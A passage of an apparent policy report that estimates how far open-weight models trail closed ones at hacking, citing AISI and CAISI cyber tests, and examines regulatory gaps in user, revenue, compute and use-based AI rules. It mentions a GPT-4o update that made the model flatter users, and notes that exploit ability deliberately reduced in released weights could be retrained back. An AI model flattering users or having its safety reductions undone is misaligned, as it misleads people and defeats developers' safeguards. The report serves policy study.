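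Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability. When closed models are improving quickly, an open model four months behind may fail at most of what the newest closed model can do. Nobody can measure the full lag until an open model has caught up, only how long it has lasted so far.

Combining many tests takes some statistics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model solves a task is

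p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, then rescales them so that 400 points means ten times the odds of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The difference is worth about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The closest match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

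### Why the estimates run from two months to eight

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technically minded novice could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

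| Open model | Who chose the tests, and what they covered | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, various subjects | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None matched; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
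| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's model was within a few points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics competitions, which CAISI also used, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and leave out results that look bad. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so its estimate deserves more weight than the two months implied by DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks. Even DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

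The lag also depends on the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Both open models did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. But a real intruder has to carry out a long attack, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant.

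AISI lists other limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably rated them slightly too low. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also don't apply to other subjects, such as biology.

The open models were already cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the long attack, at 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the DeepSeek model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models elsewhere. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts partly make up for a lower chance of success on each, provided the model can complete every step at all.

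### Kimi K3, a large gap and an ordinary lag

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together before the weights came out. On an attack test called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

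The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for getting part of the way. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

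The institutes correctly called this "significantly below" the frontier. But Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network. By that measure, Kimi K3 was between five and six months behind, well within AISI's range. The closed models had improved sharply in April, so a lag of the usual length now meant a much larger difference in ability.

These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' because it came only from ExploitBench. The testers also switched off the American companies' filters, so the comparison shows what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would have got less help with hacking from the American models.

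### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The April leap began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to put on general sale. Anthropic gave access to the partners in a new programme, Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It described the aim as a "head start" for defenders. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

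Independent tests supported much of this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence, Ho (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

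Anthropic expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, but it took about three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by the end of April AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which completed the same attack in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter tasks. OpenAI put strict filters on the public version and kept a less filtered one for vetted defenders. Without those filters, Anthropic's restriction would have been nearly pointless within a month.

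Open weights are a separate matter, because no later decision by the developer can restrict them. Counting from 7 April, the published lags give these dates for an open model of similar ability:

| Lag applied | Basis | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 | Early August to early November 2026 |
| 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI, most of 2025 | Early October 2026 to early February 2027 |

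AISI warned against using its figure this way because open developers might not repeat such a large jump within the usual lag. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, they might have been expected to take seven months longer than usual to match it, until the spring of 2027.

#### What the tests found by December

Kimi K3, whose weights were released in late July, still fell short of Mythos Preview, with 17 steps against 22. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 for Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to the Preview, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These were Z.ai's own figures, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but Z.ai took the result seriously enough to hold the weights back for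 two weeks. It writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training.

The clearest evidence came from Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale in late October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. On 8 December the British institute reported that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches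 Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so these results can't show which model is better. They do make it unlikely that the open model is far behind Mythos 5 as it was in June.

The lag behind Mythos 5 is therefore about five months. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as the Preview, which seems safe to assume of a successor, then open-weight models had caught up with the Preview by early November, about seven months after Anthropic restricted it. That is at the late end of the projection from AISI's July figure, a month earlier than CAISI's projection, and well before the spring of 2027. The comparison is indirect because AISI changed its networks in between, and the Preview itself also changed. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly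 in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version was completing The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts.

The test may also understate what a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can do. Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). AISI tested the model without modifying it, but someone with the weights could try to train that ability back in. The earlier experiments on removing knowledge from finished models suggest that such retraining would often work.

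It is hard to say how much of the seven months was due to Anthropic's restriction. Open developers were already about half a year behind, partly because of limited money and chips. The restriction may have slowed them a little more by leaving them fewer of the model's answers to distil. It certainly stopped ordinary customers, including criminals, from using the model in April.

### What is the delay good for?

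Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the best-known answer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes restricting the most advanced models at any given time from restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models are feasible to track because they need enormous computing clusters. But once someone has reached a given ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, and a gaming computer is often enough within a couple of years. A government that tried to contain the ability permanently would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

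Toner therefore treats the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control also hinders good uses.

On this view, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the ability, possibly before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. Testers can lengthen the buffer by giving earlier warning, and developers can lengthen it by holding back open releases for a while, which Toner supports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave this kind of warning when it said that open-weight models would probably match the most capable closed models of late 2026 in 2027.

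#### The work that has to fit inside it

To prepare for hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't a security specialist.

To remove a flaw from ordinary software, someone must find it, write a fix, test it and send it out, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Project Glasswing helps most with the early steps, because its members write the software. The clinic with 200 users has no access to Mythos and can't repair an operating system. But it can install updates promptly, limit who has access to what, and keep logs, which is roughly what AISI advised organisations to do after testing the Preview.

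Installing a published fix is urgent because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. ExploitBench imitates this situation by giving the model both the vulnerable program and the patch that repairs it, according to CAISI's description of the test. In July, the best closed models could often use these to take full control of a machine, but the best open model could not. Once open models can, every clinic that is slow to update will be easier to attack.

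Suppose that half the computers still lacking a fix install it every two months, a rate invented for illustration. About 9 per cent would remain exposed after seven months, and 25 per cent after four. A four-month buffer would therefore still protect most machines, but nearly three times as many would be exposed when the attackers' tools arrived as with a seven-month buffer. A two-week pause like Z.ai's would leave about 85 per cent exposed if defenders learned of the flaws only when it began. Z.ai used its pause to have vetted security partners evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is useful, but much less so than giving everyone else time to install fixes.

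Some work can't be sped up enough to finish within the lag. If the clinic's scanner runs on software that nobody updates any more, and buying another takes 18 months, the clinic can't replace it in time whether the lag is four months or ten. It would have to do something quicker, such as taking the scanner off the network.

Who gets access during the buffer matters as much as its length. In the spring, the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, and in June a US export directive (covered in a later section) barred foreign nationals from accessing it. Such limits make a leak less likely, but they also leave fewer people fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since widened access by opening Glasswing to applications from security teams, with three tiers of access (Anthropic (2026)).

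#### If progress speeds up

If the lag between closed and open models stays the same in months, the capability gap between them still widens when progress speeds up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles at least every eight months. At a doubling time of eight months, defenders with the best closed models can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as attackers with open ones can if the lag is four months, and 1.8 times as long if it is seven. If the doubling time fell to four months, a seven-month lag would let defenders handle tasks 3.4 times as long. Defenders with the newest models would then have a larger advantage over attackers without them, provided they could deploy those models quickly. Everyone else would face a larger jump in attacks with no more time to prepare.

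The buffers also begin to overlap. By early December, when AISI reported that an open model had matched Mythos 5, two newer OpenAI models had already broken into the network that had stopped both the open model and Mythos 5. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail in such conditions. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

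Biology is a harder case, because its defences are mostly physical. Toner's examples are screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Few of these can be finished in four months, or even in ten. The lag may also be no longer than for hacking. The safety organisation SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too, and found that it refused none of those tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That leaves early warning as the main way to gain time. Toner thought the warning had already come for one danger, models that help novices make known pathogens, and that the preparations should start at once.

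## What do rules based on the size of a deployment leave out?

Some laws impose their heaviest duties only when a service has enough users or a company earns enough money. A company of any size can publish a model's weights, and the model can then reach millions of people without adding users to the company's service or increasing its revenue.

### How the main size triggers work

The simplest user threshold is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. The European Union's *DSA Recital 76* argues that services with such large audiences can cause different and greater harm to society than small ones, so their providers should take more care.

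On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on numbers OpenAI had declared. According to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

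The count covers people who use the service. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a search engine's users include anyone who submits a query and sees results on the provider's interface, with or without an account. OpenAI reported 159.1 million such users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, a fraction of its EU users.

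The EU's AI Act treats the size of a deployment as one factor among several. Its strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. Five describe the model itself, including its number of weights, training data and test results. The other two are the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure, and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Even when a model passes that number, the Commission must consider the other criteria.

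California's SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. It combines a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the model with a threshold of $500 million for the developer's revenue in the previous year. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among several changes legislators made to meet objections, along with dropping independent audits and excluding models below the compute threshold.

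The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

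New York's change from spending to revenue matters especially for open-weight developers. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and give the model away. It would have counted as a large developer under the first version, but it doesn't under the final one because it has almost no revenue.

### A small firm with a million downloads

A hypothetical Californian firm has 30 staff, 40 business customers and $20 million in annual revenue. It trains a capable language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights on Hugging Face in March 2027 under a standard open-source licence. Within a year, people have downloaded the model a million times.

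**Under the DSA**, the firm has no duties as a very large service, because it runs neither a platform nor a search engine. Visitors to the model's page are using Hugging Face, so they count towards Hugging Face's total. Even if all million downloads came from different Europeans in a single month, they would be only about 2 per cent of the threshold. Someone who runs the model at home isn't using any online service, so their use doesn't count towards any service's total.

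The DSA might apply if a designated social network built the model into its product. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission has indicated that large AI models could fall under the law in this way. The network, not the firm, would then have to assess the risks.

**Under the AI Act**, the firm does have duties from the day of release, because the Act covers providers that offer a model in the EU "for payment or for free" (Future of Life Institute, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but the open-source licence exempts it from most of the other paperwork.

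It's less clear whether the downloads count towards the 10,000 registered business users. Annex XIII doesn't define "registered", but anonymous downloads probably don't count, and people can download most models on Hugging Face without an account. If the firm made every company sign up before downloading, its list might pass 10,000 and trigger the presumption of high reach. A developer that keeps track of who has its model can therefore appear to a regulator to have a wider reach than one that doesn't.

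The European Commission could designate the model without counting any users. It has said in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The firm would then have to evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, though protection against theft would achieve little for weights that anyone can download.

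Under SB 53 and RAISE, the firm has no duties, because its model is below 10^26 FLOP. California's law does count publishing weights as deployment, since the text at AGORA defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. But its duties depend first on how much computing the training took.

The firm's duties change with the compute, as long as its revenue stays at $20 million:

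| Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Copyright policy and summary of training data | None |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the weights | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The same | A short public report at or before release, and reports of critical safety incidents |

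Few firms of this size could afford the training run in the bottom row. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros, so a run 20 times as large would have cost hundreds of millions or more at the time. A firm that did train such a model would have to publish details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk or summarise any risk tests, because the law requires these only of large developers.

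Unless the Commission used its power to designate the model, every entry in the table would be the same if nobody had downloaded it.

### When customers and users are different people

A user threshold works when an operator's customers are roughly the people its model reaches. That is mostly true of a closed model, because requests go through the operator's service. It stops being true when other operators run copies of the model. Suppose a thousand operators each run a search chatbot on the firm's model, with 100,000 European users apiece. Together they have up to 100 million users, more than twice the DSA threshold, but each operator is at about 0.2 per cent of it, and the firm that trained the model still has 40 customers.

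Similarly, ChatGPT's designation applies to the service and seems unlikely to extend to copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on other people's servers.

These examples show two problems. The first is that the law leaves out small developers and doesn't add up the users of many small operators. Lawmakers could fix this by rewriting the definitions, for instance by counting everyone who uses a copy or derivative of a model among its developer's users. The second is that no one knows how many people use the copies, and new definitions wouldn't change that. Under the DSA, a provider counts its own users and the Commission can check the result against other data. When a model is copied, the developer can't see who is using the copies, the host sees only downloads, and each operator knows only about its own users.

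A threshold based on downloads would be a poor substitute because downloads are an unreliable measure of use. When a group repackages someone else's model, a regulator would also have to decide whether to count its downloads toward that group or the original developer.

Both gaps affect incident reporting. A developer covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. But a developer that can't see the copies of its model may never discover the incident. The definition of an incident includes "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Someone who alters an open-weight model usually has permission under its licence, so a death caused by an altered copy might not count as an incident unless it was part of a much larger catastrophe.

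Rules triggered by user numbers also take effect slowly. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission hoped to finish its decision in the first quarter of 2026 but made it at the end of August, so the duties will begin about 15 months after the announcement. A late rule can still change what users of a service get, but it would not change copies of published weights made during those 15 months.

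### User limits in licences

Some developers set size thresholds in their own licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's licence requires qualifying businesses that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display its branding.

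These terms count the users of whoever is running the copy, so the threshold at least applies to the right party. But they seem designed mainly to protect the developer's business and get it credit. None of the thousand search chatbots would come near Meta's limit. Kimi K3's conditions also exempt internal use, which gives nobody else access to the software, its outputs or its abilities. The conditions wouldn't apply to a bank that ran the model for all its staff, or to an attacker who kept it private and used it to look for flaws in other people's software.

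A licence term based on deployment size can also affect the developer's legal position. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users doesn't count as free and open-source. A developer that included such a term would probably lose the AI Act's exemption from paperwork, which the invented firm gets by using a standard licence.

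### What size limits do well

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. If writing a safety plan, running the tests and paying for outside review cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that would be a tenth of the small firm's revenue, but only 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. The small firm might stop publishing models or sell itself to a larger company. Legislators have repeatedly made allowances for this. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified the AI Act's documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms.

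Rules based on deployment size also suit harms that grow with one operator's audience. If the chance and severity of harm per use are about the same everywhere, the operators with the most users cause most of the harm. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was this kind of fault, since it affected a huge number of people through a single service.

The DSA's data rules should help with similar problems. Researchers at AlgorithmWatch are already using them to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect ChatGPT's designation to allow the same kind of study there. A model on one person's laptop has no noticeable effect on a newspaper's traffic, so leaving it out of a rule on the largest services makes little difference.

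The case for size-based rules is weaker for the harms SB 53 covers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One user might be enough to cause such an incident, and a developer's revenue doesn't indicate who that user is. The revenue threshold makes sense only as a guess about who can build a model capable of this harm. The guess will usually be right as long as dangerous abilities require enormous spending and the companies that spend most also sell most.

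### Would a compute threshold do better?

The usual proposal for fixing a size trigger is to drop the revenue test and rely on training compute. Compute has the advantage of staying the same however many copies of the model people make and whoever runs them. A developer can also estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold would also cover the start-up with $2 billion of investors' money and no sales.

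But several of the open-weight models in earlier sections fall below the existing compute thresholds. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the chip's rated peak of about 10^15 operations a second, that would be 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and real training runs operate well below the peak. So the run was below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below California's 10^26, although the model scored about as well on biology as the closed o4-mini.

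The gap is wider for the image models behind the sexual deepfakes. Training the first public version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on an older chip, or roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP at typical efficiency. That is about 1/200 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A compute threshold set for frontier language models would not have helped the people most clearly hurt by altered open models so far.

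Better training methods make a fixed line weaker every year. If the compute needed to reach some ability halves every h years, then after t years it is

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about 3.3 × h years. With a halving time of one year, it would slip under the EU's line in a little over three years, and with eight months, in just over two. These rates are only illustrations, but any steady improvement leads to the same result eventually.

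Lawmakers expected this and provided for updates. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. However, both laws aim these updates at the most advanced models. The EU's thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art", and California's definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier. Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed ability is relevant because a model that can attack a weakly defended company network in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it would no longer be considered advanced.

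A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would have to keep falling, and it would cover more and more harmless models, many of them from the universities and small firms that size limits are supposed to protect.

According to JD Supra, the original text of New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. JD Supra notes that California's law has no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the final version as covering the same models as California's law. Even the original clause would have missed distillation as cheap as Stanford's Alpaca, though Alpaca was not dangerous.

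Two models can also be trained with the same amount of compute and learn different things. O'Brien and colleagues used almost the same amount to train their filtered and unfiltered models, and only the unfiltered ones had detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. A regulator could still use compute to decide which models to test first, but it would also need the power to test a smaller model when there was reason for concern. The AI Act gives the Commission a version of that power, which it can use only if it learns about the model in time.

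## What do rules based on the sensitivity of a use leave out?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down. The requirements were meant to prevent disasters, such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage.

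Newsom faulted SB 1047 in his veto message for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the most expensive ones could give the public false confidence.

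The first objection amounts to a call for use-based rules, which suit a hospital or a bank but are a poor match for the disasters the bill addressed. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can ask for it at home, which no regulator would list as a high-risk setting. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, doesn't take the setting into account either.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

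The EU's AI Act has the most detailed set of use-based rules. Its Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area, such as marking exams or ranking job applicants. The rules also cover AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

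The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the logs.

A provider can also decide that a system in one of the eight areas isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in a public database. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, this year's amendments kept the registration but cut the information it must contain, which will make such systems harder to track.

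Several activities are exempt from the Act:

- **Research.** The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems and models that somebody developed and put into service solely for scientific research.
- **Personal use.** People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers.
- **Open-source systems.** The Act leaves these alone unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or need a label telling people that they are dealing with AI. (General-purpose models have a separate open-source exemption, which the next section covers.)

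The high-risk duties haven't started, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. They were due in August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

The Omnibus also lets a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline keep supplying units of the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach any number of employers later, all outside the high-risk rules. The exemption makes sense for factory machines, where each unit costs money to build, but software can be supplied to more customers without that limit.

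### China's rule on services to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, label certain content, and stop and report illegal output. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

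The measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption.

Open-weight models therefore fall largely outside the measures once someone runs them privately. Graham Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) suggests why Beijing has tolerated this. A dissident with a private copy would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor their posts. The best models also need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and their weights already contain some political restrictions. This explanation is reasonable for political speech, which needs an audience, but much less convincing for fraud or hacking, where the attacker may need only one victim, possibly in another country.

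### One model in four settings

Suppose the open-weight language model behind the clinic's assistant is also used in four other places, all starting with the same weights.

| Setting | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory alters the model to study its safety | Exempt as scientific research | Don't apply | Data protection law, if personal data is involved |
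| An employer uses it to rank job applicants | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Don't apply | Discrimination and data protection law |
| A company offers it to the public as a chatbot | The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI | Apply if the public in mainland China can use it | Consumer law |
| A gang runs it privately to write fraudulent letters | No high-risk duties, because fraud isn't a listed use | Don't apply | Criminal law |

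The laboratory's exemption depends on its research purpose, but a copy of the model can be used for other purposes. If a student posts the altered weights online, the research exemption no longer applies. A file of weights alone isn't a high-risk system, so the Act would regulate it only if the duties on general-purpose models apply.

Whether an employer's use of a model is high-risk depends on the task. Ranking applicants is high-risk, but summarising the minutes of a staff meeting with the same copy on the same server is not. In December 2026, however, neither use carries high-risk duties, so a rejected applicant has to rely on older laws.

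The chatbot is the only one of the four with a new AI-specific duty under both sets of rules. The European duty has applied since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It is light, since an on-screen notice satisfies most of it.

The gang causes the most harm but has the fewest duties. The Act does ban AI that uses deceptive techniques to cause significant harm. A prosecutor might apply that ban to some scams, but it would add little because fraud was already a crime.

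### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people use it. Their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, is the best-known argument for considering more than the model itself.

Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is the file, not the text, and the model never receives the file, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They similarly argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary questions about growing and handling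 cells, and that a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists.

They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for a specific use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas research on frontier models mostly looks at dangers that don't depend on any one application.

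#### Simple models in high-stakes places

A crude model can also do serious harm when it is put to a sensitive use. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that even a logistic regression can discriminate severely when a lender or an employer relies on it. A logistic regression is a formula that multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Fitting one with ten weights to 100,000 past loans might take 10^9 FLOP, a hundred trillion times less than the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, so no compute threshold could sensibly include it.

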